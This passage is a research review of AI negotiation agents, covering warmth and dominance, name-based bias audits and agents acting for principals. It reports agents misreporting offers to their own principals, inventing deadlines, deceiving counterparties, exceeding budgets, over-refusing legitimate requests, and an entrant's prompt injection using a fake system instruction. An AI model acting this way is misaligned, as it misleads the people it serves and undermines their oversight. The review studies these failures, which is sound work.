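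Dominance had weaker and less consistent effects. In the chair sale, 50 extra points of dominance were associated with $3 more overall and $4 more per completed deal. In the table sale, dominance made no significant difference on either measure. In the employment contract, it improved results in completed deals by 28 points but did not significantly raise the overall result.

Agents also gained more from the other side's warmth than from their own. In the table exercise, a 50-point increase in the counterparty's warmth was associated with $13.50 more for the agent, compared with $6 for the same increase in its own warmth. The pattern was the same in the other three exercises. A principal who instructs an agent to be pleasant therefore benefits the other side, and a principal can benefit from other people's pleasant agents without having one.

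Entrants mostly drew the wrong lesson from the first round. The organisers compared the instructions that 157 people wrote for both rounds. After seeing how their agents had ranked, these people on average made them colder and more dominant. The organisers suggest that competition pushed people toward toughness. People in the sugar-bowl research expected the opposite, that warmth would get them a better price, so intuitions about warmth and toughness do not seem reliable.

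### Did warm agents find better deals?

Friendliness helps people find better trades in integrative bargaining. The competition's organisers report that warm agents also created more joint value, but their figures suggest a more mundane explanation than friendliness.

In the employment exercise, a completed contract was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, and the total barely varied from one contract to the next. A failure left each side with 500 points, or 1,000 together. An agent that closed 44% of its negotiations, the lowest rate in the exercise, should therefore have produced an average joint value of

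0.44 × 4,290 + 0.56 × 1,000 ≈ 2,450

The actual lowest average was 2,457. The same calculation for the highest closing rate, 84%, gives about 3,760, and the actual highest average was 3,772. So the range comes almost entirely from how often agents agreed rather than how good their agreements were. Among completed contracts, warmth had no significant effect on joint value in either exercise.

The winning entry, NegoMate, analysed its aims and the importance of each issue before every negotiation and set the limits at which it would walk away. MIT Sloan credits NegoMate's success to this preparation. By the arithmetic above, any advantage it had in joint value came mostly from closing more contracts.

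A similar problem affects the finding that warm agents made a better impression. After each negotiation, the agents filled in a standard questionnaire about how fairly and how well the other side had treated them. Completed deals received nearly the same rating, about 5.7, whichever agents made them, and another 50 points of warmth raised that rating by 0.02 or less. The ratings mostly reflect whether there was a deal, and seem to depend little on how politely the other side behaved.

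The organisers checked such ratings against people's. They took transcripts of negotiations that had involved people, told a model to adopt each person's point of view, and compared its answers with the person's. The correlation over 228 cases was 0.58, so the model's ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in people's. This is a respectable correlation for a summary of someone's feelings, though some of the agreement may again come from the model and the person both noticing whether a deal was made. It does not validate the very small differences in ratings between completed deals.

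### What the counterparties were responding to

An agent negotiating only on price would accept a good offer from a rude counterparty. If GPT-4o-mini turned down such offers because of their tone, it was following an inherited human habit that cost its principal money. MIT Sloan's account of agents walking away from tactics in The Art of the Deal suggests that this happened. But ruthless instructions change an agent's offers as well as its tone, and an agent that demands nearly everything and never concedes will fail to close deals even with opponents that don't react to tone. The sugar-bowl study avoided this problem by varying only the wording, but in the competition offers and wording varied together.

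The scores also mix temperament with knowledge of negotiation and care in reading the rules. GPT-4.5's definition of dominance included advice on how to set an anchor and use one's alternatives, which a knowledgeable negotiator would write down whatever their temperament. Its definition of warmth included improving the other side's impression, which the organisers had announced as a judging criterion, so an entrant who had read the rules carefully would tend to score as warm. One of the organisers rated a fifth of the texts by hand and broadly agreed with GPT-4.5, with reliabilities of 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance. This agreement shows that the two applied the definitions in much the same way, but it doesn't show whether a high warmth score reflects warmth or care.

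The organisers reproduce an exchange that shows some of the model's limits. An agent called Mr. Nice Guy, with a warmth score of 95 and a dominance score of 20, offered a chair for $100. The buyer's agent objected that a local store had a similar one for $120 and asked for a price closer to that. Mr. Nice Guy thanked it, came down to $90 and then $85, and accepted $80 as a "gesture of goodwill". Both agents treated the store's higher price as a reason for a discount, when it was a reason to pay more. A stronger model would probably have avoided this mistake, and might also respond differently to flattery and threats. Because GPT-4o-mini was on both sides of every negotiation, the competition cannot show whether other models react to warmth in the same way.

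The negotiations were also short, averaging about seven messages for the table sales and about twenty for the rental contracts, and no agent remembered an earlier encounter. In a lasting business relationship, a ruthless agent would get a reputation, and a very generous one might too. Prompt injection, in which an agent puts a fake system instruction in its messages, worked well for one entrant and has no equivalent among people.

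### Setting the personality deliberately

Because entrants chose their own wording, warm instructions may have differed from cold ones in length, care and many other respects. Researchers could address this by assigning the warmth themselves, as *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes. They would set an agent's warmth and dominance, say at 50 out of 100 each, vary one while holding the other constant, and record how much the agent earns, how large the joint gain is and how the counterparty feels.

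Experiments that assign personalities to human negotiators are hard to run. People told to be "somewhat warm" interpret it differently, and few can stay both very warm and very dominant for long. Vaccaro and Curhan expect that agents can, even when a counterparty is hostile. If so, researchers could pair every personality with every other. They could also switch an agent from warm to dominant halfway through a negotiation to test whether warmth helps mostly at the start.

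A model's role can drift with the conversation, so its expected steadiness needs checking in each case. Vaccaro and Curhan recommend verifying an agent's personality with questionnaires, human ratings and analysis of its messages. They also warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 on its scale may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that the same settings may produce different behaviour in different models.

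Their larger aim is to learn about human negotiators by studying agents, and they are more careful about this. An agent can write warm messages without having anything like the disposition behind a person's warmth. They describe results from agents as "informative rather than interchangeable" with results from people, and suggest combining a large experiment on agents with a small one on people.

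A small study with people could be used to correct the result of a large experiment with agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warmth raises the deal rate by 12 percentage points in thousands of negotiations between agents. In the small study, warmth raises the rate by 5 points among people and by 11 points among agents under the same conditions. The agents overstate the effect by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 6 = 6 points. The large experiment reduces the influence of chance, and the correction removes the agents' bias if that bias is the same in both experiments.

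That condition may be hard to meet for the very theories Vaccaro and Curhan want to test. Language models' training data probably includes the standard negotiation textbooks and many summaries of them. If an agent rewards a counterparty for being soft on people and hard on the problem, it may be reproducing the textbooks' advice, and its behavior would then not be independent evidence that the advice works on people. The human part of such a study would have to include the situations where the textbooks make their strongest claims.

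## Audits that change only the principal's name or description

The agents in the used-car experiment did not know their principals' gender. An audit tests what a model does when it has such information. The researcher sends the model the same request many times, changing only one cue to the principal's race, gender or status, and averages the numbers in the answers for each group to even out chance variation. If the averages differ by more than chance would produce, the cue caused the difference, because nothing else in the request changed.

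Audits often use a name to signal race, because models may refuse to answer when a request states someone's race. But a name can also suggest age or social class, so a difference in results between names is not always due to race.

### Car dealers and paired testers

The method comes from research on people. Ayres and Siegelman, in *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), sent 38 testers to 153 dealerships around Chicago. Two testers, one of them always a white man, bargained separately at each dealership for the same model of car. They were 28 to 32 years old, wore similar clothes and followed the same script. After the dealer's first offer, each tester bid roughly what the car had cost the dealer, then raised the bid by a fixed rule, which at some dealerships was to split the difference. The testers did not know the study was about discrimination.

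| Tester | Dealer's average profit at first offer | Dealer's average profit at final offer | Final gap from white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 | – |
| White women | $1,127 | $657 | $92 (not significant) |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 | $411 |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,101 |

In 43.5% of the pairs, the white man's first offer, before any haggling, was lower than the other tester's final one.

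Only five of the testers were Black men, so traits those five happened to share could have affected their result. Ayres (1995) summarises an earlier Chicago test in which Black women faced the largest markup, more than three times that of white men, and Black men faced more than twice that of white men. The evidence that dealers discriminated is therefore stronger than the evidence about which group fared worst.

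Dealers may have acted out of hostility, or they may have used race and gender to guess a customer's reservation price. Ayres and Siegelman found more support for the second explanation. Black testers did no better at minority-owned dealerships or with Black salespeople. Dealers opened at the full sticker price with only 9% of the white men but 29% of the other testers. In a survey from that period, 61% of Black respondents and 31% of white respondents believed that sticker prices were not negotiable, and a dealer who knew this could profit by opening high with Black customers. But Black testers got no better offers in the suburbs, even though a long trip from the city should have signalled that they were willing to shop around. Dealers also made openly racist or sexist remarks in about 4% of the visits.

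### What to offer for a bicycle

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, applied the method to language models. In one of their 42 requests, a user wants to buy a bicycle from a named person and asks what to offer first. They used 40 names and sent each version 100 times. The name belongs to the seller, so this audit tests how a model treats the counterparty, not the principal. These are GPT-4's average suggestions:

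| Seller's name suggests | No details | Make, model and year | The same details and a guide-book value of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | $226 | $351 | $396 |
| Black man | $86 | $340 | $394 |
| White woman | $81 | $332 | $394 |
| Black woman | $61 | $336 | $393 |

The results in the first column are striking, but the scenario is unrealistic because a buyer normally knows what bicycle is for sale. GPT-4 had to guess the bicycle's value from only a name. The newer GPT-4o produced a narrower gap on the same request, from $197 for white men to $144 for Black women.

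When given a reference price, GPT-4 suggested about 79% of it for every group. Anchoring, usually a weakness in a negotiator, made the advice fairer here. The effect was nearly as strong for a car with a guide-book value of $15,000, although GPT-4 still suggested $217 more for white men ($12,475) than for Black men ($12,258).

Descriptions without a price were less reliable. When the request gave no details about a house, GPT-4 suggested offering Black male sellers more than white male sellers. When the request described the house, GPT-4 suggested $270,735 for Black men and $296,336 for white men. Some answers included an explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. A principal who wants to avoid such guesses should give the agent a price to work from, not just a longer description.

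The seller usually loses from a low suggestion. The buyer may save money, or may miss out on the bicycle by making an insulting offer.

### What salary to ask for

In salary advice, the person described is the one the model is supposed to help. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, had users describe themselves with a phrase such as "I am a female" or "I am a migrant" and ask what salary to request as their opening figure. The job was a junior or senior post in one of five fields in Denver. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, answered each version 30 times.

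Sorokovikova and colleagues compared descriptions by sex, by ethnicity and by migrant status. Of 400 comparisons, 111 (27.8%) showed a significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. Women often got lower figures than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than expatriates. When the researchers assigned such descriptions to the models themselves and had them answer exam questions, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference.

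Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the descriptions with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher salary suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. This comparison is deliberately extreme, and a count of significant differences doesn't measure how large they are. Few people introduce themselves this way, so a model may reasonably assume that the user considers the description relevant. They reply that an assistant with a memory may already know these details from earlier conversations.

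Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested newer models with subtler cues, signalling gender only through first names and pronouns. They sent 80,000 requests about equally qualified candidates to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, by $5,820 on average. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Each model answered the same number of requests, so the average gap without Claude is about $2,450.

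The models also ranked 25 employment terms by priority. The odds of giving remote or hybrid work a higher priority were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was nearly as large. Stock options and relocation help ranked higher for men. When 500 American adults rated how strongly each term suggested a breadwinner or a caregiver, their ratings correlated strongly with the models' gender differences (absolute correlation 0.71). None of the requests mentioned children or a preference for flexible work.

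In integrative bargaining, an agent that guesses its principal's preferences from a first name will sometimes make the wrong trade. Suppose it gives up $5,000 in salary to get the principal two days a week at home. A principal who values those days at $8,000 gains $3,000, while one who values them at $1,000 loses $4,000.

### How the form of the question affects the gap

Salary gaps can be smaller. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), the models received a biography with each name and suggested salaries for women that were on average 0.73% (GPT-3.5) or 1.17% (Llama 3) lower than for men. As with the guide-book price, the biographies may have left the models less to guess.

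Some audits find no reliable gap. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) covers hiring, lending and medical triage, using cases that are identical except for the name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of its 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Whether the researchers asked for a rating or a ranking mattered about as much as the names did. The same paper cites Tonneau and colleagues' analysis of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues to the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped. An audit that uses first names may therefore miss a bias that dialect would trigger, or find one that stating the person's gender would not trigger.

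Instructions to be unbiased may not solve the problem. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes work by Karvonen and Marks in which such instructions suppressed gaps in simplified hiring tasks but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail.

### Prejudice, prediction or a guess at preferences

The right response to a gap between principals depends on its cause. The model may be copying discrimination in its training text, correctly predicting how the market treats a group, or guessing what the principal wants.

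Discrimination is one of the human bargaining habits an agent can copy. If a woman's agent asks for less than her employer would readily pay, it treats her unfairly and negotiates badly, and asking for more would fix both problems.

A correct prediction is harder to eliminate because acting on it can be profitable. If sellers with certain names accept less, an agent that opens with lower offers to them saves its principal money, and principals who choose agents by their financial results will keep choosing agents that do this. The prediction can also become self-fulfilling. If agents set lower targets for women because women earn less, women may ask for less and go on earning less. Salinas and colleagues accept that some people may consider certain gaps justified, but argue that anyone who imposes such a gap should first weigh its advantages and disadvantages. They regard their results as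 possible evidence of what American law calls disparate impact, in which a practice harms a group without a sound reason, even unintentionally.

A guess about preferences may be right for many members of a group and still be wrong for the principal. Born and colleagues consider such a guess discrimination even when the average is accurate, because the individual hasn't said what they want. A fairly simple remedy is for the agent to ask. Such a guess explains the models' ranking of employment terms better than it explains the lower salary targets, because few people want less pay unless they get something in return.

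Further audits could help distinguish these causes. If the gap disappears when candidates state their priorities, the model was probably guessing at preferences. Researchers can also write prompts from the employer's side. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT, some written as the employee and some as the employer. When an employer asks what to offer a woman, the answer isn't meant to suit her, so a gap in those answers would point to prejudice or a market prediction. Comparing the gap with actual pay for the same job could show whether the prediction was accurate, though a model can also copy prejudice that happens to match the market.

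Born and colleagues did not run such tests on their four models, and they say their design cannot identify the source of the gap. The match with human stereotypes is consistent with both copying and guessing.

### From advice to completed deals

Advice is weaker evidence than a deal because the user may ignore it, the counterparty may refuse the recommended terms, and a more modest request may prevent a failed negotiation. In a human example, Ayres and Siegelman sent testers to bargain with car dealers but not to buy. Dealers' final offers to Black men had a markup about nine percentage points higher than their offers to white men. Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso's *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination* found that Black and Hispanic buyers paid about 2% more than others in actual offline sales, and that differences in income, education and search costs explained 65% of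 that gap. The two studies covered different buyers, but they suggest that a gap in offers can be much larger than the gap in prices paid. Real customers can bargain differently from a script or go to another dealer.

Haggling can also widen a gap. In the Chicago study, the gap between Black and white men grew from $935 at the first offer to $1,101 at the last. An audit that records only opening advice would miss such a change.

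Few audits cover a whole negotiation. Khaki and Choi, in a 2026 article in the journal *Mathematics*, had GPT-4 Turbo play buyers and sellers of both genders and four racial groups. Either side earned more when it knew the other's gender and race than when neither was disclosed. Giving buyers an additional persona reduced the bias. This suggests that disclosing a principal's identity to the counterparty can cost the principal money, but the result alone doesn't show which groups lose most. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and there appears to be no audit of complete negotiations by race or gender, or repeat of the bicycle test, for current models.

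Three related papers from 2026 leave this gap open. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* covers whole negotiations but varies the language and the buyer's persona. In 432 negotiations with a Qwen model, switching between English and Korean changed the agreement rate by 13.9 percentage points, although a difference of zero was within the margin of error. The difference developed during the haggling, not at the opening offer. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* reports 506 cases of bias among 804 pairings of an everyday activity with race, gender or political views. Agents told to be different people made different choices, as role coherence predicts, but the choices were hypothetical. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* tests agents that set a separate price for each customer, and leaves identity out to measure only pricing skill.

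A better audit could use the car sale. The reservation prices would stay at $18,000 and $22,000, and researchers would give the seller's name to neither agent, only the seller's agent, only the buyer's agent, or both. The cause would be the seller's agent if the seller earned less when only that agent knew the name, and the buyer's agent if the loss appeared only when the buyer's agent knew it. Failed sales would have to count as zero surplus, because otherwise an agent that drove away half its counterparties could look fair.

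An agent can also protect its principal by concealing their identity. *Private Again* (2026) argues that much modern discrimination depends on data about an identifiable buyer, such as location or purchase history, which an agent can withhold. This anonymity also makes any remaining discrimination harder to prove, because the buyer can no longer show that the seller knew which group they belonged to.

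## Experiments on whether the principal takes part in the negotiation

In most of the experiments described so far, the principal's role ended once the bargaining began. A car owner with a real agent would probably want to hear about the offers, change the plan and approve the final price. Human representatives often bargain differently when their principals stay involved. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents do too.

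### Human representatives

Psychologists have studied the question at least since Klimoski and Ash's *Accountability and negotiator behavior* (1974), which Pan and colleagues cite as a precedent. In one experiment, bargainers who had to answer to a group made more extreme first offers, took longer and failed to agree more often than those who did not. In *Groups and solos in context* (1997), O'Connor found that people who negotiated alone also became more competitive when they had to answer to others. Members of a negotiating team shared the pressure, so each felt little responsibility for the result.

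Having to answer to others does not always make people tougher, and Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984) called accountability "a two-edged sword" in the title of their study. *Outcome and Process Accountability in Negotiation* (Simões, 2011) links the competitive effect to accountability for the outcome. In a study by De Dreu, Koole and Steinel, *Unfixing the Fixed Pie* (2000), negotiators held accountable for how they negotiated became less inclined to see one side's gain as the other's loss and reached more integrative agreements.

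Representing others can also affect honesty. In a 2020 study by Aaldering, Zerres and Steinel, which Pan and colleagues also cite, 173 people imagined negotiating with a rival team that had the same idea for an advertising campaign. Those representing a team were more willing to make false promises or misrepresent facts than those negotiating for themselves (average ratings of 3.54 and 3.03), although no team member had expressed a view. In a later experiment, 109 students bargained with a computer by sending ready-made messages. They sent an average of 3.9 deceptive messages if their supposed teammates tolerated deception and 1.8 if the teammates opposed it. In two further experiments, people were about as willing to deceive when their teammates merely favoured competitive bargaining as when their teammates tolerated deception.

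### The same game with and without a principal

Pan and colleagues built a framework called PRESENT, which has two versions of each of seven games, some of them from NegotiationArena. In one version, the agent read its principal's preferences in its instructions and then bargained alone. In the other, a language model (GPT-5.6 Terra) played the principal, and the agent had to ask the principal what it wanted. The counterparty's agent always worked alone and ran on the same model as the first agent. The researchers tested eight models and ran 100 negotiations per model in each version of each game, for a total of 11,200.

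In one of their transcripts, for example, two campers divide three packages of firewood, three of food and three of water. Both value a package of firewood at 5 points. The first values a package of food at 4 and water at 3, and the second values water at 4 and food at 3. If they fail to agree, each gets 5 points.

Before the first offer, the first camper, acting as principal, told its agent to ask for all the firewood and two packages of food, and to concede water first. The agent made that proposal. The counterparty replied that it wanted one package of firewood, one of food and two of water. The agent could have accepted or made another proposal, but it consulted its principal in a private channel, and the principal approved the offer. After the agent accepted, the principal had to confirm the exact terms before the deal became final. The principal never saw the messages between the two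 agents.

The first camper got 21 points and the second got 16. Each could have got one more point by trading the first camper's single package of water for the second's single package of food. Neither the agent nor its principal looked for that trade.

### Higher earnings when one number is at stake

On average, agents with an active principal earned 13.7% more. The gains differed greatly between games:

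| Game | What the sides negotiate | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | Price of an item | +35.8% |
| Ultimatum | Division of $100 | +25.9% |
| Service Contract | Hourly rate and length of contract | +19.2% |
| Bike Sale | Price | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | Price | +1.4% |
| CaSiNo (the camping game) | Three kinds of supplies | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Deal or No Deal | Books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

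Seven of the eight models earned significantly more. Among these, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most (19.0%) and GPT-5.6 Terra the least (9.6%). The eighth, Claude Sonnet 5, gained 1.7%, which was not significant.

Each percentage is the change as a share of the largest average payoff in that game, so the percentages are hard to compare across games. In the car sale, Pan and colleagues count the whole price as the seller's payoff, including the part below the seller's limit of $12,000. If the car typically sells for $12,500, a gain of 1.4% is worth $175. In the bicycle sale, they count only the part of the price above the seller's limit of $650. At a typical price of $700, a gain of 12.4% is worth about $6.

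The gains in the price games may have come at the counterparty's expense. The main experiment gave only one side an active principal, so it does not show whether anyone would benefit if both sides had one. Results did not improve in the two games that call for integrative bargaining.

Agents with an active principal also bargained more aggressively. Their opening offers were on average 0.30 standard deviations more extreme, although they were milder in Deal or No Deal and did not change significantly in two other games. Their concessions were smaller in six of the seven games, but much of that difference arose because the agents made more offers, 5.0 on average instead of 2.9. Smaller steps do not necessarily mean that an agent gave up less in total. An agent that comes down by $20 concedes about $10.50 per step with 2.9 offers and $5 per step with 5.0.

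Agents also presented their principals' wishes as fixed limits more often, in 17.4% of negotiations compared with 2.9%. One principal described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but its agent told the counterparty that the figure was "non-negotiable". Such claims were barely correlated with payoffs (0.08), and they could make a principal lose a deal it would have accepted.

### False reports and invented deadlines

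Pan and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check the transcripts for misconduct. Misconduct towards the counterparty meant misstating the offers or the state of the negotiation, inventing urgency, or promising things outside the negotiation. It occurred in 2.6% of cases when agents worked alone and 5.5% when they had an active principal. Most of the increase came from misstatements, such as an agent's claim that the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the real figure was $200.

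In 14.3% of negotiations, agents misled their own principals, usually by misreporting an offer. One principal told its agent to propose $42 and accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent accepted $43 at once, then reported that the other side had held firm. Another agent said it would finalise a deal unless its principal objected within two minutes, although the game had no such time limit.

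The 14.3% average includes large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its principal in half of its negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Without Haiku, the average falls to about 9%. The 14.3% also has no baseline to compare it with, because an agent without an active principal has nobody to mislead. It measures how unreliable the agents' reports were. Only the misconduct towards counterparties can show whether a principal's presence made agents behave worse.

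Many of these cases may be errors rather than lies. The judge saw the messages and offers but not the agents' private reasoning, and its definitions did not require intent. In the $43 case, the agent had not forgotten the instruction to offer $42 first, because it mentioned the instruction in its reasoning and then argued for skipping it.

Misconduct was almost uncorrelated with payoffs, so a principal who compares agents only by the prices they get will not notice which ones give false reports. The result also makes it less likely that agents misbehave because doing so raises their payoffs. In *PieArena*, by contrast, lying was associated with slightly larger shares of the surplus.

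A low correlation is weak evidence when the behaviour is rare, however. If misconduct occurs in a fraction p of negotiations and payoffs in those negotiations differ by D standard deviations, the correlation is

r = D × √(p(1 − p))

Agents misreported offers to their principals in 13% of negotiations. The correlation between misreporting and payoff was 0.03, which amounts to a difference of only about 0.09 standard deviations, so misreporting evidently brings little or no money. Agents invented urgency to pressure counterparties in only 0.9% of negotiations. At that rate, even a tactic that raised the payoff by half a standard deviation would show a correlation of less than 0.05, so a low correlation would not rule out that false deadlines work.

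### Is it the principal's presence or its advice?

An active principal takes part in the conversation and gives advice. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues added a passive principal. It passed on its preferences word for word at the start, answered every later question with "I'll leave it to you" and approved every deal. They also tested a principal that gave proper advice at the start and was passive afterwards.

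| Principal | Change in payoff | Misconduct towards principal | Misconduct towards counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| None | – | – | 2.6% |

Agents with a passive principal had the same information as agents working alone and earned practically the same. The higher earnings of agents with an active principal therefore came from the principal's advice, about half of which was given before the first offer. Compared with agents working alone, misconduct towards the counterparty rose even with a passive principal, though much less than with an active one.

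The advice came from a capable language model acting as a second negotiator. In the ultimatum game, Pan and colleagues found an average gain of 10.8% with Claude Sonnet 5 as the principal and 24.9% with GPT-5.6 Terra. In the bicycle sale, Sonnet 5's advice produced the larger gain. A human principal might help less than either model. In the coloured-chip experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues, people who could override a model's recommendations did hardly better than people without help.

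Another weakness of the main comparison is that only agents without an active principal read the preferences directly. The others had to learn them in conversation and could misunderstand them. In a further test on some of the models and games, Pan and colleagues also gave the preferences to agents with an active principal. Payoffs hardly changed (a gain of 24.2%, compared with 24.0% in the standard version) and misconduct did not decrease, so missing information cannot explain either effect.

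Removing the approval step had a larger effect, reducing misconduct towards the principal from 13.4% to 4.3% while payoffs stayed about the same. Agents evidently give many of their false reports when they ask for approval, a step meant to protect the principal. Software can reduce the danger by showing the principal the actual terms. In one game, an agent told its principal to expect two hats and a ball, although the counterparty had offered only the hats. The software attached the real offer to the approval request, the agent blamed "the system" for the discrepancy, and the principal refused.

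Negotiations with an active principal also lasted longer, which gave the agent more chances to make mistakes. When Pan and colleagues controlled for the number of turns, the increase in misconduct towards counterparties shrank from 2.9 to 2.0 percentage points. That control does not fully account for the extra work, because an agent can exchange several messages with its principal within one turn. The agent then has to keep track of two conversations and may confuse them.

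The judge's errors also matter because the misconduct it looked for was rare. One of the researchers labeled 20 negotiations, and the judge scored 0.84 on F1 against those labels for whole negotiations. F1 is 1 only if the judge finds every case and raises no false alarms. Longer transcripts also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm, which could account for part of the increase.

### Whose side is the agent on?

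Three of Pan and colleagues' games come from PrincipalBench, a test that Li and Shi (2026) introduce in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* It has 75 tasks in which an agent represents a principal and another model plays the counterparty, trying to get information or concessions from the agent. Li and Shi expect agents to fail because developers train them to help whoever they are talking to, and in a negotiation that is often the other side.

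In one task, the owner of a Honda Civic asks $15,000, will accept no less than $12,000, and tells the agent to hide both this limit and any eagerness to sell. Li and Shi use a similar sale to illustrate how an agent can fail within two messages. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent reveals the $12,000 limit. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash and threatens to leave. The agent gives in to the pressure, accepts less than the limit, and weakens the seller's position by adding that the seller seems motivated. Other tasks test whether an agent puts a secret into a document it drafts, reveals confidential information about a third person, or refuses harmless requests.

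Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the tasks, with and without special instructions about loyalty. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of cases. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, and GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%. These last three leaked information in only 3% of cases but refused legitimate requests in 67%. The nine models with the lowest failure rates leaked in 12% and refused in 14%, and on new tasks they leaked in 18%. A principal who mainly wants to keep a price limit secret could therefore choose the wrong model by looking only at the overall failure rate.

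The loyalty instructions told agents to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims they could not verify, and to keep public offers strictly inside the principal's limit. These instructions did not consistently improve the nine better models, and they made the three that refused too much even worse. They also led agents to mistake their own principals for the adversary. In a separate set of 12 requests from principals, agents wrongly refused nine, but only three when the software labelled each message with the kind of person the agent was talking to. Training smaller models for loyalty also did not remove the trade-off between leaking and refusing.

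Li and Shi point to a similar trade-off in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. According to the report, training the previous version in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

PrincipalBench does not test Li and Shi's belief that agreeableness from post-training causes the leaks. They also did not check whether the three models that refused so often are as cautious in ordinary conversations. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills for customers. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a much larger test, with 10,298 examples covering both information a counterparty could exploit and attempts to steer an agent's decisions.

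### Did agents inherit the habits of human representatives?

Like people who are accountable to someone, agents with an active principal open higher, concede less and are more willing to mislead the other side. The payoff results suggest that most of this toughness comes simply from following a good adviser's instructions, which also explains the agents' higher earnings. If agents had instead learned from human text that a representative must impress the people they represent, a passive principal should have been enough to improve their results, and it was not.

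Agents misbehaved more when the principal was passive, which looks more like the human finding, since people also became more willing to deceive when they merely represented a team. But human representatives deceive the other side to help their own, whereas these agents misled their own principals more often than their counterparties and apparently gained little by it. If the agents confused their two conversations, that would explain many of the false statements they made to principals and counterparties. Agreeableness could explain others, such as telling a principal that an offer is better than it is, but not the invented deadlines. Pan and colleagues say that their experiments do not fully explain the changes.

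In a further experiment, researchers could have agents hold a private exchange of the same length with a record-keeping program instead of a principal. If the agents misstated offers as often as they do with a principal, the extra text would be the likely cause. Researchers could also vary whether the principal approves of deception while keeping its bargaining advice the same. People deceived more when their teammates tolerated it, so an agent that had inherited this habit should deceive more when its principal approves, even without an instruction to lie.

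## Simulated shopping: overspending, leaked budgets and manipulation

People who send an agent shopping usually give it a spending limit and some personal details, then let it deal unsupervised with sellers who would profit from knowing both. Researchers have built simulated shops to test how well agents protect the user's money and information, and what sellers can persuade the agents to do.

### Haggling on a budget

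Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, collected 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and real estate) and had agents haggle over 50 of them. They gave both agents the retail price, and also gave the seller's agent a wholesale cost estimated by GPT-4o and the buyer's agent the buyer's budget. Each of nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

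The researchers repeated each sale with five budgets. These are the amounts for a Toyota Camry in their collection, with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596:

| Budget | Amount | Prices within both sides' limits |
|---|---|---|
| 120% of retail | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| Retail | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Halfway between retail and wholesale | $24,296 | $21,596 to $24,296 |
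| Wholesale | $21,596 | Only $21,596 |
| 80% of wholesale | $17,277 | None |

To measure what a weaker agent costs, the researchers compared 39 sales that every pairing had completed, using DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline. Against an R1 seller, buyers using GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B paid about 2% more than the baseline, and buyers using Qwen2.5-14B paid 1.1% more. Real estate dominates these figures, since the average payment was over $1.4 million. The average percentage discount, which gives cheap products more weight, was 6.1% for R1 and 3.0% for GPT-3.5, a difference of about $840 on the Camry.

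Weaker models lost more as sellers. R1 paid 14% less when it bought from GPT-3.5 than when it bought from a copy of itself. The 14% is lost revenue, though Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe it as the seller earning 14% less. Profit falls by a larger percentage because the seller still has to cover the wholesale cost. At the average discounts, the seller's profit on the Camry would fall from about $3,750 to about $715. Strong agents have also done better than weak ones in markets with real goods.

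### Broken budgets and early settlement

Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its budget in 11.8% of its negotiations, GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and Qwen2.5-14B in 4.8%. The other six models did so in 0.4% to 3.0%. Every case occurred with the three budgets below the retail price, where Qwen2.5-7B's rate averaged almost 20%, so overspending would hurt people with little money most.

Results for newer models suggest that an agent may exceed its budget because it loses track of the limit. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B went over budget 8.4% of the time when it answered directly and 1.4% when it reasoned first. Eagerness to agree does not explain the overspending well, because the model also closed fewer deals when it answered directly (44%, compared with 53%). GPT-5.4 went over budget 0.4% of the time without reasoning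 and never with it.

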